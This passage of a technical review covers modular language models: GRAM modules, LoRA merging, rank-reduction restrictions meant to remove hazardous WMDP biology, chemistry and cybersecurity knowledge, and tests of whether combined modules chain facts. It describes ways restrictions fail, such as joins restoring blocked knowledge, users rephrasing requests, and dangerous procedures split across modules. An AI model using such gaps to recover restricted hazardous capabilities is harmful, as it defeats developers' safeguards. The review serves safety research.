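GRAM's modules seem to combine slightly less than cleanly. The score on general text drops from 0.960 with only the virology module on to 0.902 with all four on, a loss equivalent to about 6% of the baseline's training run. When the researchers raised the strength of one module from zero to full, performance on general text stayed flat. If each module has no effect on general text and the effects are additive, the score with all four on should be about 0.96. The measured score is about 0.06 lower for GRAM, and the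 corresponding gap for LoRA is about 0.19. GRAM's gap is close to the size of the error margins (± 0.042 and ± 0.030), so it may be partly noise. Both configurations use the same three trained models, so comparing them within each model would measure the difference more precisely than comparing two averages.

Of the 16 possible configurations, Roland and colleagues evaluated six: the core alone, each of the four modules alone, and all four together. They did not test the six pairs or the four groups of three, and they published subject-by-subject values for only two of the six configurations they evaluated. The good result with all four modules on makes it more plausible that the ten untested configurations also work well, provided that adding modules does not cancel out interference within a smaller set. These results all come from one model size, because the tests on models from 50 million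 to 5 billion weights used only the virology module.

Loss on virology papers is also a limited measure, because it shows how well a model predicts such papers, not whether it can plan an experiment or find a flaw in a program. Roland and colleagues note that loss usually predicts performance on practical tasks but may not fully capture it. The models also had no instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to answer requests and refuse some of them. The researchers do not know whether that training would preserve or erode the separation between modules.

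Most importantly for premise 3, the experiment does not test for new capabilities. Each test text covers one subject, so none requires knowledge of both virology and programming. Even if some did, an average over many tokens could hide a rare but important gain. If two modules together let the model complete one dangerous passage in ten thousand that it could not complete with either alone, the average loss would barely change. The experiment therefore supports approximate additivity on ordinary text from each subject, but does not show what the combined model can do with a request that spans several.

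### Why GRAM modules might combine better

Roland and colleagues write that they have no clear explanation for why GRAM combines better than LoRA. They add, on a discussion site where they also posted the work, that GRAM's advantages over LoRA rest on "two isolated experiments" and may not hold in general. Their appendices contain evidence relevant to several explanations, but not enough to establish which is correct.

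Random activation is the obvious candidate, since it trains the model to handle general text with an unexpected module on. The researchers varied how often they used it when training on children's stories. Without it, the ratio on general stories was 0.98 with every module off and 0.87 with one on. When a random module was on for 40% to 80% of the general batches, both values were about 0.93. At 100%, the core came to depend on having a module, and its score with every module off fell to 0.79.

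Random activation therefore protects general performance from a single module. The researchers did not measure two or more modules together at any setting, so the experiment can't show whether this protection extends to combinations. Exposure to general text can't be the whole explanation. The LoRA adapters also trained on it, with one general batch for every sensitive one, and a single adapter hardly harmed general performance. The difference may be that GRAM's core can adjust to the modules, while LoRA's core is frozen before the adapters exist.

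The shape of the modules could matter too. If U and V are the two matrices of the core MLP and σ is the non-linear function, a GRAM layer with two modules computes

Vσ(Uh) + V₁σ(U₁h) + V₂σ(U₂h).

Each module has its own hidden units, so within the layer the contributions add exactly. The LoRA adapters in this experiment change both matrices of the core MLP, which gives

(V + ΔV₁ + ΔV₂)σ((U + ΔU₁ + ΔU₂)h).

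Here the two adapters share the same hidden units, and one adapter's change to V acts on the other's change to U. So LoRA adapters can interact inside a single layer, while GRAM modules interact only through what they pass to later layers.

An experiment on models with 100 million weights seems to count against this explanation. Roland and colleagues swapped the module types, training LoRA adapters with GRAM's rules and small MLPs with ordinary fine-tuning. The scores depended on the training method and hardly at all on the module type. But Roland and colleagues report only how well these models kept and removed subjects, and give no results with all four modules on. Testing the same four models with all their modules on would show whether the module type or the training method makes modules combine well.

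Another possibility is that the LoRA adapters learn some of the same things. GRAM's core learns from all four subjects, so it can store knowledge that they share. Each LoRA adapter starts from a frozen model that was trained on none of them, so it has to learn the shared knowledge itself. Three of the four subjects consist mainly of scientific papers. If their adapters each learn the same adjustment to academic writing, adding the adapters together applies it three times. This would fit the high interaction that Zhu and colleagues found between two copies of the same code module. The core's training data included general papers, which should reduce the effect, but they made up only 1% of the data.

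If overshooting is the cause, adding the adapters at reduced strength should recover part of the loss, as it did in some of the merges described earlier. Roland and colleagues report results only for adding them at full strength, the simplest way to combine LoRA adapters. GRAM beats that method, but a better one might narrow the gap.

The researchers also trained a version of GRAM with the labels removed from half of the data, to imitate imperfect labelling. On the unlabelled half, they kept every module active and updated them all. With all modules off, this model had a ratio of 0.60 on the sensitive subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering and for LoRA, both of which had to treat unlabelled text as general. This version could have helped to answer the question because all its modules had been active together during training, but the researchers tested it only with all of them off.

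### Other designs with several parts active

*DEMix Layers* (2021) describes an earlier design in which every layer has a separate expert for each domain of text. Users can add or remove experts, and can mix them for text that fits no single domain. Mixed experts share a fixed total weight, so giving more to one leaves less for the others. GRAM modules, by contrast, each keep their full strength when several are switched on.

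Roland and colleagues trained their own version of DEMix on the children's stories, and it reached a ratio of only 0.18 on the topics that were switched on. DEMix has no shared core MLP, so each expert had to learn basic language from its own small share of the data. The poor result shows the value of a shared core. It doesn't show how DEMix experts combine, because this version ran only one expert at a time.

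Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, divide a model much more finely. They trained a model with a billion weights on Wikipedia and treated each of about six million articles as a separate source. Every layer has 500 hidden units that are always on and a pool of 8,000 others. Each article switches on its own pseudo-random set of 100 pool units, so each pool unit is shared by about 75,000 articles. Switching off an article's set removed most facts found only in that article but preserved facts shared with other articles.

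In every test, exactly one article's set was on. To simulate removal, Ghosal and colleagues replaced the article's own set with that of the most similar article. A question that draws on two articles also activates only the closer article's set, and the researchers leave such questions to future work. Switching on two sets would activate about 199 units from the pool, and the model was never trained with that number active. The design allows an enormous number of combinations, but there is no evidence yet about how any of them behaves.

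FlexOlmo offers much more evidence, because Shi and colleagues built it to run several experts at once. Their largest version has a public expert and seven specialists, and its router chooses four of the eight for each token. On 31 tasks, the public model averaged 42.4, the best specialist 41.8 and the combination 52.4. Some of the results by subject are:

| Test | Public model | Best specialist | Combination |
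|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 | 48.5 |
| Code | 1.1 | 21.0 | 17.2 |
| Poetry writing | 47.8 | 67.5 | 62.2 |
| News writing | 76.0 | 77.7 | 80.7 |
| Scientific literature | 48.1 | 52.0 | 54.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 55.9 | 56.5 | 60.4 |

The specialist alone did better in mathematics, code and poetry, but the combined model beat every individual model in the other eight of the eleven test groups. The specialists seem to be ordinary models that Shi and colleagues trained further on one data set, not the combined model with a single expert switched on. The losses and gains therefore reflect both the effect of adding other experts and a difference in training.

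On MMLU, the combination improved on the public model by 4.5 points, while no specialist improved on it by more than 0.6. Routing alone could produce this gain, without any capability that the parts lack. Suppose an exam is half biology and half history, and one expert can answer only the biology questions and another only the history questions. Each scores 50%, but a router that always picks the right expert scores 100%. To find a new capability, an evaluator would have to look for individual questions that every part gets wrong and the combination gets right.

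FlexOlmo also provides the clearest evidence that training can prepare modules for combinations that did not occur during training. Shi and colleagues train each specialist alongside a frozen copy of the same public expert, but never alongside another specialist. In a four-expert version, the combined model averaged 46.7 with this preparation and 38.8 without it. On mathematics, it scored 51.5 with the preparation and 19.3 without it. This makes it more likely that GRAM's modules combine well because each has trained alongside the same core, although GRAM's core keeps changing while FlexOlmo's public expert stays frozen.

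Shi and colleagues also tested removal. When they took out the news expert, news writing got worse and the other tasks changed little. The public expert is always present, so the seven removable specialists allow 128 configurations. This test covers one configuration besides the complete set.

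## Combining restrictions on what a model can do

Developers can also remove capabilities from a complete model, and may remove several for the same user. An anonymous user might lose access to hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity capabilities, while a vetted laboratory loses access to only one of them. With removable blocks, each restriction deletes its own term from a sum. Vanagas and colleagues studied restrictions that all act on the same matrices, so one restriction can change the effect of another. They measured whether combined restrictions still worked and whether the rest of the model stayed useful.

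### Meet and join

The main model was Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion weights and 84 adjustable matrices, each a product BA. Lowering a matrix's setting drops the last columns of B and the last rows of A, so every higher setting keeps everything a lower one keeps.

For example, a smaller model might have two such matrices, each with settings from 0 to 9. A configuration is then a pair of numbers, and (9, 9) is the complete model. If the biology restriction is (3, 8) and the chemistry restriction is (6, 2), a user under both gets the lower setting for each matrix, (3, 2), which is called the meet. The join takes the higher setting for each matrix, (6, 8).

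The meet takes the lower of the two settings for each matrix, so where two restrictions lower the same matrix, only the stricter one has an effect. Applying the same restriction twice changes nothing, because the lower of 3 and 3 is 3, whereas adding the same task vector twice doubles its effect. The rule for restrictions depends on the settings being nested. If one restriction kept columns 1 and 2 of B and another kept columns 2 and 3, neither would be the lower setting, and applying both would keep only column 2, which matches neither restriction.

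In training, Vanagas and colleagues alternated between lowering every matrix to the same rank and lowering one to three matrices, picked at random, to independently chosen ranks. Their combined restriction for all three subjects lowers 11 matrices to specific ranks, so the model was not trained with this pattern, just as GRAM was not trained with all its modules on.

Two users who pool their answers can pass each question to whichever of their models handles it better, so on any subject the pair does at least as well as its better member. Vanagas and colleagues proved this, and they represent the pair by the join because it is the lowest configuration that is at least as high as both. They did not prove that the pair can do no better than the join. If each model correctly answers a different half of the questions, users who can tell which answer to trust could get nearly all of them right,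 and the join might not. Testing the join is therefore useful as a warning, but it doesn't show the most that the users could do together.

Joins also undo restrictions easily. Vanagas and colleagues formed four joins from their three restrictions, and three of the joins were identical to the complete model because the restrictions lowered different matrices. If a developer blocks biology for two users by lowering different matrices for each, the join of the two configurations has all of the model's biology knowledge. The developer can avoid this by building both configurations on the same biology restriction. In the small example, the join of (3, 2) and (3, 8) is (3, 8), which still contains the shared restriction.

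Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, found the same asymmetry in a more abstract setting, where an agent holds a set of capabilities and fixed rules determine which of them together unlock another. Any part of a safe set is safe, so the overlap of two safe sets is safe. Their union may not be, because a rule may need one capability from each. By definition, adding a capability in this setting never removes another. Whether this is true of a language model has to be tested.

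### The argument that restrictions survive combination

Vanagas and colleagues summarise their results in the phrase "security composes, utility does not". The argument for the first half runs as follows.

1. Every setting in the meet is at or below the matching setting in each restriction.
2. Lowering settings never raises accuracy on the forbidden subject.
3. One of the restrictions, alone, keeps accuracy on that subject within a margin ε of guessing.
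4. Therefore the meet also keeps it within ε of guessing.

Premise 1 is true by definition, and one test per restriction can establish premise 3. With four answer options, guessing scores 25%. If the biology restriction lowers the model's biology score to 27%, the score should stay at or below 27% whatever other restrictions a developer adds. The effects don't have to be additive, so this argument requires a weaker assumption than premise 2 of the argument from separate tests.

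The argument depends on the second premise, the monotonicity assumption. Rauba and colleagues, who designed the mechanism, wrote that they generally expected it to hold on average, because a lower setting leaves the model fewer computations to draw on. This is a good reason to think the best possible model at a low setting is no better than the best possible one at a high setting. But a trained model isn't the best possible model at any setting, and some of the computations it loses at a lower setting may have been hurting its performance.

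Evidence of this existed before anyone proposed the mechanism. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, removed the weaker components from matrices in a single layer of the language model GPT-J, without further training. Its accuracy on a set of factual questions rose from 13.3% to 24.1%. On many of the questions that only the reduced model got right, the complete model had answered with a common word such as "the" or "of". The complete model had stored the right answer, but the removed components had kept it from giving that answer. Restricting a model on one dangerous subject could expose weakly stored facts about another in the same way.

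Vanagas and colleagues tested the assumption by lowering one matrix at a time to various levels and scoring the model on several groups of questions. Accuracy rose in 383 of 2,016 measurements (19%), by up to 4.3 points. Some of these rises may be due to chance, since a change with no real effect would raise a measured score about as often as it lowered it. Vanagas and colleagues still treat the assumption as false for single changes.

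The argument can still hold, because it uses the assumption only for the step from a single restriction to a meet. If accuracy rises by at most ξ at that step, the meet stays within ε + ξ of guessing. On questions not used to choose the restrictions, no meet restored more than 2.4 points of the accuracy that a single restriction had removed, and none of these rises was statistically significant. If 2.4 points is the limit, a subject held to 27% by a single restriction would stay below 29.5%. But 2.4 points is only the largest rise among the meets tested, and applying it to an untested meet assumes that meet resembles them.

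### How much the restrictions removed

The results for premise 3 were much worse. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each configuration of Qwen3-1.7B lost on held-out questions. The three hazardous subjects come from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions related to weapons and hacking. "Related" subjects are college biology, chemistry and computer science, and "unrelated" ones are philosophy, history, law and economics. The last column compares each configuration's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) on ordinary text with that of the complete model.

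| Restrictions applied | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity | Related | Unrelated | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.09 |
| Chemistry | 3.9 | 5.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 1.10 |
| Cybersecurity | 3.8 | 4.9 | −1.0 | 0.6 | −1.9 | 1.12 |
| Biology, chemistry | 6.8 | 6.9 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 1.18 |
| Biology, cybersecurity | 5.0 | 9.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.22 |
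| Chemistry, cybersecurity | 3.5 | 6.9 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.27 |
| All three | 6.1 | 9.0 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.37 |

The complete model scores about 65% on the biology questions. A restriction would have to lower that score by about 40 points to reduce the model to guessing, but the biology restriction lowers it by 3.8. With all three restrictions, the model still scores 59%. The experiment therefore supports the claim that adding a restriction does not undo an earlier one, but no configuration tested comes close to preventing the model from using its knowledge of a subject.

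The restrictions are also not very selective. The biology restriction lowers the model's performance more in chemistry than in biology, and the cybersecurity restriction lowers performance in biology and chemistry while slightly improving it in cybersecurity. General damage that affects several subjects at once probably explains part of the apparent reinforcement between restrictions.

The study produced no working cybersecurity restriction, because none stayed within the maximum perplexity ratio of 1.10 that Vanagas and colleagues had set in advance. The table shows the one that came closest. To find out why none met the limit, they lowered each of the 84 matrices alone to each of its nine reduced levels. Among the changes that stayed within the limit, a strong one (at the 90th percentile) cut the model's answer margin by about 8% in cybersecurity, compared with 20% in biology and 24% in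 chemistry. Part of the difference arises because the complete model answers only 43% of the cybersecurity questions correctly, which leaves fewer correct answers to remove. On matched sets of questions that the complete model got right, the changes affected cybersecurity much as they affected biology.

They repeated the work on SmolLM2-1.7B, a model of the same size from another developer. The chemistry restriction failed on that model, and accuracy on held-out chemistry questions was 4.1 points higher with the restriction than without it. Nobody has tested larger models in this way. The multiple-choice format also limits the results, since picking the right option out of four is much easier than planning an experiment or writing an exploit. All the figures are averages over fixed questions. A determined user would rephrase a request until something worked, so the monotonicity assumption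 would have to hold for the most effective phrasing as well as the average one.

### Useful skills lost in combination

For useful skills, the same reasoning gives only a lower bound on the loss in accuracy, while a developer wants an upper bound. If lowering settings never raises accuracy, the meet loses at least as much as the more harmful of the two restrictions does alone.

Vanagas and colleagues proved that the separate losses are not enough to determine this. Any upper limit on the combined loss that is calculated from the two separate losses and holds for every model of this kind must be 100% when both separate losses are zero. The proof extends the earlier margin example to every useful question, with each restriction removing more than half of the margin but not all of it.

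This statement concerns the worst case and accuracy. Recording margins would give an evaluator some warning, but the margins were only roughly additive on held-out questions. The relation between combined and separate effects was nearly linear, with a slope of 0.66.

The same mechanism appeared in the trained model. On the related college subjects, Qwen3-1.7B answered 92 held-out questions correctly under the biology restriction alone and also under the chemistry restriction alone. With both applied, it got three of them wrong. The loss is small, and with so few questions the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 9%.

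SmolLM2 lost far more accuracy on the unrelated subjects, falling 17.1 points with all three restrictions combined, although each one alone changed accuracy by at most 1.6 points. If the effects added, the combined loss would have been at most 4.8 points. This is the study's clearest case of restrictions that look harmless alone but do serious damage together. The effect was about equally large on the questions used to choose the restrictions.

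The effect on fluency is more predictable. If two restrictions each add a fixed amount to the loss, their perplexity ratios multiply. For biology and cybersecurity, the product is 1.09 × 1.12 = 1.22, which matches the measured ratio. For all three restrictions, the product is 1.34 and the measured ratio is 1.37. The increases in loss are therefore nearly additive, but restrictions that each meet the 1.10 limit can still exceed it when combined, since three at 1.10 would give 1.33. To keep the combined ratio of three restrictions under 1.10, a developer would have to hold each one to about 1.03.

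No meet of independently chosen restrictions stayed within the limit in 24 runs with Qwen and four with SmolLM2. Searching for one configuration that restricted several subjects at once did produce meets within the limit. A developer who took that approach would need a separate search for every set of subjects (seven searches instead of three for three subjects) and could no longer assemble a user's configuration from finished parts. Researchers who remove knowledge permanently, called unlearning, often face the same choice. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) treats the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity parts of WMDP as separate targets, so its tests do not measure how much removing all three would harm the model's performance.

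Unlearning one thing after another can do much greater damage. In *MLUBench*, Li, Chi and colleagues (2026) trained models that process images and text to unlearn four groups of entities in turn, such as animals, buildings and famous people. With one standard method, the score on TruthfulQA, a general question-answering test, fell from 0.528 after the first removal to 0.155 after the second and 0.005 after the third. The forgetting score collapsed too, but this doesn't mean the knowledge came back, because the measure scores clear refusals highly and gibberish as zero. When they instead trained a separate refusal adapter for each group and left the base model unchanged, general scores fell by less than 0.6%. They report that several of these adapters can be merged without interference.

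The damage depends heavily on the method. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), one method reduced the knowledge a model was supposed to keep by 37.1% between the first and fourth removals, while a modified version reduced it by 3.0%. The modified version also removed the targeted knowledge less thoroughly as the removals went on, which explains part of its advantage.

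Another approach is to block a skill instead of weakening it. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (Li, Sun and Weng, 2025) proposes two methods, one of which takes this approach. It records the region where a layer's internal values fall when the model uses a skill, such as mathematics or coding, and stops the model's answer whenever the values enter that region. In most tests, this cut performance on the targeted skill by more than 80%, while performance on other skills and on the MMLU exam questions fell by less than 10%.

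The theorem does not apply to this kind of blocking. If each block operates independently, the combination loses a useful question only when at least one block catches it, so the combined loss is at most the sum of the separate losses. Two blocks that each lose 2% of useful questions lose at most 4% together. But the model keeps the whole skill, and a request that the detector misses can still draw on all of it. Reducing the rank of the matrices is meant to remove the skill, but each restriction also uses up some of the margin that other skills depend on.

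### Results that reversed on new questions

Before measuring anything, Vanagas and colleagues divided each set of questions into two halves. They used the first half to search for restrictions and looked at the results on the second half only once, at the end. Several findings from the first half did not replicate on the second.

The tests on Qwen used 13 restrictions, combined into 54 pairs and 24 triples. Comparing each combination with each restriction in it, on that restriction's own subject, gave 180 records. A record is called sub-additive if the combination suppressed the subject less than the single restriction did. This condition is stricter than falling short of the sum of the separate effects, and it is exactly what premise 2 forbids. On the search half, 102 of the 180 records were sub-additive, so restrictions seemed to weaken each other more often than not. On the held-out half,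 only 35 were. For SmolLM2, the number fell from 25 of 36 on the search half to 17 on the held-out half, where almost half of the records were still sub-additive even though the typical combination deepened the suppression.

The chemistry restriction shows how this happened. On the search half, it removed 16.0 points of chemistry accuracy, and adding the biology restriction appeared to reduce this to 9.2. On the held-out half, it removed 5.3 points alone and 6.9 with the biology restriction added. The search had picked the chemistry restriction from many candidates partly because it happened to do well on the search half, so chance inflated its result there. The combination wasn't picked that way, so its result was less inflated and looked weak by comparison.

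Reusing the questions also hid the harm done by single restrictions. All three seemed to raise accuracy on the related college subjects by 1.7 to 2.9 points on the search half, but lowered it on the held-out half. An evaluator who relied on the search half would have been too pessimistic about whether restrictions hold in combination and too optimistic about how each one affects related subjects, so reusing questions is not a cautious choice.

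A proposed safety check failed in the same way. Vanagas and colleagues had predicted that restrictions that only hide knowledge, leaving it readable in the model's internal values, would stop working when combined with others. If that were true, evaluators could detect hidden knowledge just by asking the model questions. The correlation between how readable the knowledge remained and how much the restriction failed was 0.88 (p = 0.0001) on the search half, but −0.39 and not significant on the held-out half.

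The best of many noisy scores tends to be too high, which statisticians call the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, ranked language models on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The top model's score was off by 2.38 points on average, and a statistical correction reduced this to 0.73. The error grows with fewer questions and a longer search. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested systems that repeatedly kept their best revision. Their measured total gain was too high by 10.8 points when revisions were selected using 16 questions, 6.1 with 64 and 1.8 with 256.

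When evaluators of modular models choose a module's strength, a merging method or a set of restrictions by its test score, luck can inflate the score of the one they choose. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, recommend fixing the shortlist of candidates first and then scoring it on separate questions. To compare combinations with single restrictions, the evaluator should fix the single restrictions and the list of combinations before seeing the new questions. Otherwise, luck can inflate the single restrictions' scores and bias the comparison.

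Holding questions back makes scores less precise. WMDP has only 408 chemistry questions, so each half has about 204, and a score near 50% on that many has a 95% interval of roughly 7 points either way. Comparing two configurations on the same questions narrows the interval, but effects of two or three points remain hard to distinguish from noise. Once an evaluator has used the held-out half to revise a restriction, testing the next version requires new questions.

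## Whether a combination solves tasks that neither module solves

Premise 3 is that combining modules produces no capability that the individual modules lack. To test it, researchers need tasks that every module fails alone. They have built several kinds of these tasks, and combinations of modules solve some of them but almost never solve others.

### Three meanings of "new capability"

In the weakest sense, a combined model has a new capability when it has several skills that its modules had only separately. *Latent Merger* (2026) describes a method for merging adapters that each hold the contents of one document. The merged model answers questions about all the documents, which no single adapter could do. But one of the adapters could already answer each question, so testing the adapters separately would have revealed each of these abilities, and premise 3 still holds.

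A combined model may also use two skills on one task. For example, to solve a word problem with very large numbers, it can use a mathematics module to work out which calculations the problem needs and a code module to write a program that performs them.

Chaining facts from different modules is harder. Suppose one module holds the fact that Alex is married to Blake, and another that Blake lives in Rome. A question about where Alex's spouse lives does not mention Blake, so the model must get the name from the first module before it can use the second. If models could chain facts freely across modules, anyone with access to two modules could obtain a dangerous procedure split between them, even though neither module alone would pass a test on it.

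### Mathematics and code on one problem

Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Soups*, trained one adapter on mathematics and another on code, both for the base model Llama-7B. They combined them with a method called CAT, which adds

α₁B₁A₁ + α₂B₂A₂

in each layer, where the strengths α₁ and α₂ can differ between layers. A short extra round of training sets the strengths while the adapters stay frozen. It uses a small sample of each skill's data and no examples of the target task.

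The target task was GSM-Hard, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems with awkward numbers. In one, a grandmother cuts each of her pies into 425,558 pieces. The model writes a Python program for each problem, and a computer runs it to get the answer.

| Adapters | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9% |
| Code | 8.0% |
| Mathematics | 14.2% |
| Both, combined with CAT | 21.1% |
| One adapter trained on both data sets | 18.8% |

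If the two adapters' effects added, the combination would solve 16.3% of the problems. It solves 4.8 points more than that, which is the interaction. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that about 5% of the problems are solved by the combination but by neither adapter alone.

They did not check individual problems. Their figure assumes that each adapter still solves every problem the base model solves, so at least 5.9% of the problems are solved by both adapters and at most 16.3% by one or both. Without that assumption, the adapters could solve entirely different problems and together solve 22.2%, more than the combination does, though this is unlikely. If each adapter independently kept 80% of the base model's successes, together they would solve at most 18.4%, and at least 2.7% of the problems would be solved only by the combination.

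Scores this low also tend to look superadditive when the adapters' effects merely add in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers). Adding the effects that way predicts a score of 18.7%. The remaining gap of 2.4 points is smaller than the comparison's sampling error of about 3 points. The combination clearly outscores either adapter alone, but the scores don't show that it does better than two additive effects would.

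Part of the gain may come from writing the answers as programs. The mathematics adapter scores 55% on ordinary problems of the same structure, so much of the difficulty of GSM-Hard lies in the arithmetic, which a program does without error. Merged models wrote a program more than 99% of the time, while the model trained on mixed data did not always do so, even when given eight worked examples. The code adapter may therefore have helped mainly by making the model answer in code. A better prompt might have achieved some of the same gain with the mathematics adapter alone.

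CAT's lead over mixed training is 2.3 points, with a sampling error of about 1.5 points assuming the two scores are independent. Three runs of CAT averaged 21.6%, but the study reports only one score for mixed training.

Results on other tasks were less consistent. On questions about biomedical texts, CAT's answers did best of all the methods when GPT-4 judged them, but worst on a measure of word overlap with the reference answers. Prabhakar and colleagues distrust that measure because the reference answers are long. When they merged adapters for three prompt formats instead of two, every merging method did worse than mixed training.

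*New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later tested CAT on different tasks, using four groups of benchmarks and two newer base models. CAT averaged 0.499 and plain averaging 0.497. Learned strengths therefore gave almost no advantage on these benchmarks, which test whether existing skills are preserved when combined. The GSM-Hard result has not been directly replicated.

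For *Realistic Evaluation of Model Merging for Compositional Generalization*, Tam, Kant and colleagues (2024) trained five language models, each on one task in one language, such as question answering in English or summarisation in Thai. They then merged the models and tested the result on new pairings, such as question answering in Thai. With most merging methods, the merged model did worse than the base model. When they merged image generators, each trained on one kind of object in one style, many of the merged models handled new pairings better than a single model trained on all the data.

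### Financial questions that neither parent answered

Ueda, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs*, looked at individual questions. They took three public models that other groups had trained further from Llama-3-8B, on finance, mathematics and Japanese. They merged each model with the base model, which amounts to reducing its strength, then merged the finance and mathematics results, and finally added Japanese. These are the results of plain task arithmetic on 18 financial tasks:

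| Model | Average score | Margin over the better parent |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35.9 | |
| Mathematics | 23.9 | |
| Finance and base | 36.5 | +0.1 |
| Mathematics and base | 27.4 | +1.8 |
| Finance and mathematics | 38.9 | +2.0 |
| Finance, mathematics and Japanese | 37.8 | −1.3 |

The margin is the merged model's lead over the better parent on each task, averaged over the tasks. Merging the finance and mathematics models yields a gain of 2.0 points, but merging the mathematics model with its own base yields nearly as much, even though the base adds no second specialist skill. Merging with the base may restore general abilities that the further training had damaged. A positive margin is therefore weak evidence that two specialist skills have combined.

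Ueda and colleagues also tried nine settings for each merge and reported the one that scored best on the same benchmark, which inflates the scores. Their three repeated runs hardly differed, but repeating a run does not correct for this selection.

In one question, a company had a 2017 investment loss of $46 million, and the task was to calculate how much the investment result would change if the 2018 figure were $20 million. The right answer is 20 − (−46) = 66. The finance parent answered 5, and the mathematics parent wrote about unrelated figures. The merged model answered 66, although it first wrongly described the −46 as a change from 2016 to 2017.

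The next question asked for the percentage change in revenue from $1,114 million to a hypothetical $2,000 million. The mathematics parent correctly answered 79.5%. The merged model needlessly rescaled the first figure and answered 0.81%.

Some newly solved questions should appear by chance. Suppose three equally skilled models each have an independent 10% chance of solving each of 100 hard questions. The first two will both fail on about 81 questions, and the third will solve about eight of those. To show a real gain, researchers would need to compare the number of newly solved questions with the number from a merge that adds no second skill. Ueda and colleagues do not make this comparison.

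*LatentSkill* (2026) reports another small gain. It merges an adapter for examining objects in a simulated household with one for picking them up. Out of 31 episodes, the merged model succeeded in four that the examining adapter alone had failed, and it failed in none where that adapter had succeeded. If gains and losses were equally likely, all four changes would go the same way one time in eight.

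### Why adding two facts does not chain them

Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should pause work on new merging methods and find out when combining adapters works at all. They prove a negative result for a simplified model with one attention layer and one MLP layer. In this model, a prompt p produces a list of hidden values, φ(p), which a matrix W turns into a score for every possible answer. Training changes only W.

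To replace an old answer to p with a new one, the smallest rank-one update is

ΔW = (e_new − e_old) φ(p)ᵀ / ‖φ(p)‖²,

where e_new has a 1 in the position of the new answer and 0 elsewhere, and e_old does the same for the old answer. On prompt p, the update raises the new answer's score by 1 and lowers the old one's by 1. On another prompt q, it makes the same change multiplied by φ(p)·φ(q) / ‖φ(p)‖², which measures how similar q looks to p.

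Suppose module 1 has learned to complete "Alex, spouse" with Blake, and module 2 has learned to complete "Blake, residence" with Rome. The prompt "Alex, spouse, residence" partly resembles both training prompts. If the similarities are 0.6 and 0.5, the merged update adds 0.6 to Blake's score and 0.5 to Rome's. This mixes the two answers. Module 2 never receives Blake as an input, because the model computes φ before either update acts.

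A developer could make Rome the top answer by giving module 2 more weight, but this fails once the modules hold more facts. Suppose they also hold the facts that Dana is married to Eli and that Eli lives in Lima. The question about Alex's spouse mentions neither Blake nor Eli, so it resembles both of module 2's training prompts only through the word "residence". Module 2 therefore raises Rome and Lima equally, and it does the same when the question is about Dana's spouse, so changing its weight cannot break the tie.

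The proof assumes a single-layer model. In a deeper network, module 1 could write a representation of Blake into an early layer's output, and module 2 could respond to it in a later layer. This interaction is the product Δ₂Δ₁x, which caused interference in earlier examples but would be useful here. It works only if the spouse fact takes effect in an earlier layer than the residence fact. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) lists the order of layers among the known obstacles to combining facts. Experiments are needed to determine whether real models can combine facts this way.

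### The spouse-and-residence experiment

Chen and colleagues made up 100 chains, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a place of residence. They trained one adapter on the spouses, one on the residences, one on both and one directly on the two-step answers. The test questions used wordings that had not appeared in training.

They combined adapters by uniform averaging and by Arrow, a method that weights the adapters for each input according to how well it matches each adapter's main direction. These are the percentages of correct two-step answers for chains with real names and places but false relationships:

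| Base model | Spouse and residence adapters, Arrow | With the two-step adapter, Arrow | With the two-step adapter, averaged | One adapter trained on both sets of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 1.0 | 73.5 | 10.8 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 3.9 | 100 | 16.7 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 7.8 | 100 | 23.5 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B | 8.8 | 95.3 | 11.8 | 5.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 14B | 3.9 | 100 | 25.5 | 9.8 |
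| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, 70B | 5.9 | 100 | 56.9 | 10.9 |

With only the two one-step adapters, no model reached 10%, and larger models did no better than small ones. Adding the two-step adapter raised scores greatly, but that adapter scores 100% by itself. Arrow succeeded by selecting the two-step adapter, which already held the answers, while averaging lost much of that adapter's ability.

The last column shows that an adapter holding both sets of facts also fails, so dividing the facts between two modules can't be the whole cause of the failures in the first column. The models seem unable to chain facts they have only just learned from fine-tuning. This control is imperfect because Chen and colleagues mention asking for step-by-step reasoning only in their tests of sets of adapters.

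### Adapters that have learned to write out the steps

Asking the combined model to reason step by step was not enough. Chen and colleagues then added worked examples to the adapters' training data, in which the model names the spouse, states where the spouse lives and then answers. The examples were about invented people, and the test still used the real names.

| Addition to the training data | Correct two-step answers with Arrow, across the six models |
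|---|---|
| None | 1–9% |
| One-step facts and worked examples, both adapters | 74–95% |
| The same examples without the written steps | 1–12% |
| Worked examples in the spouse adapter only | 9–13% |
| Worked examples in the residence adapter only | 11–35% |
| Worked examples with other pairs of relations, such as a spouse's place of study | 43–92% |

Once the model has written "Blake", the rest of the task is a one-step question about Blake, which the residence adapter has learned to answer. Arrow can favour a different adapter at each point in the text, whereas averaging gives every adapter the same weight throughout and reached only 2–15% with the full set of worked examples.

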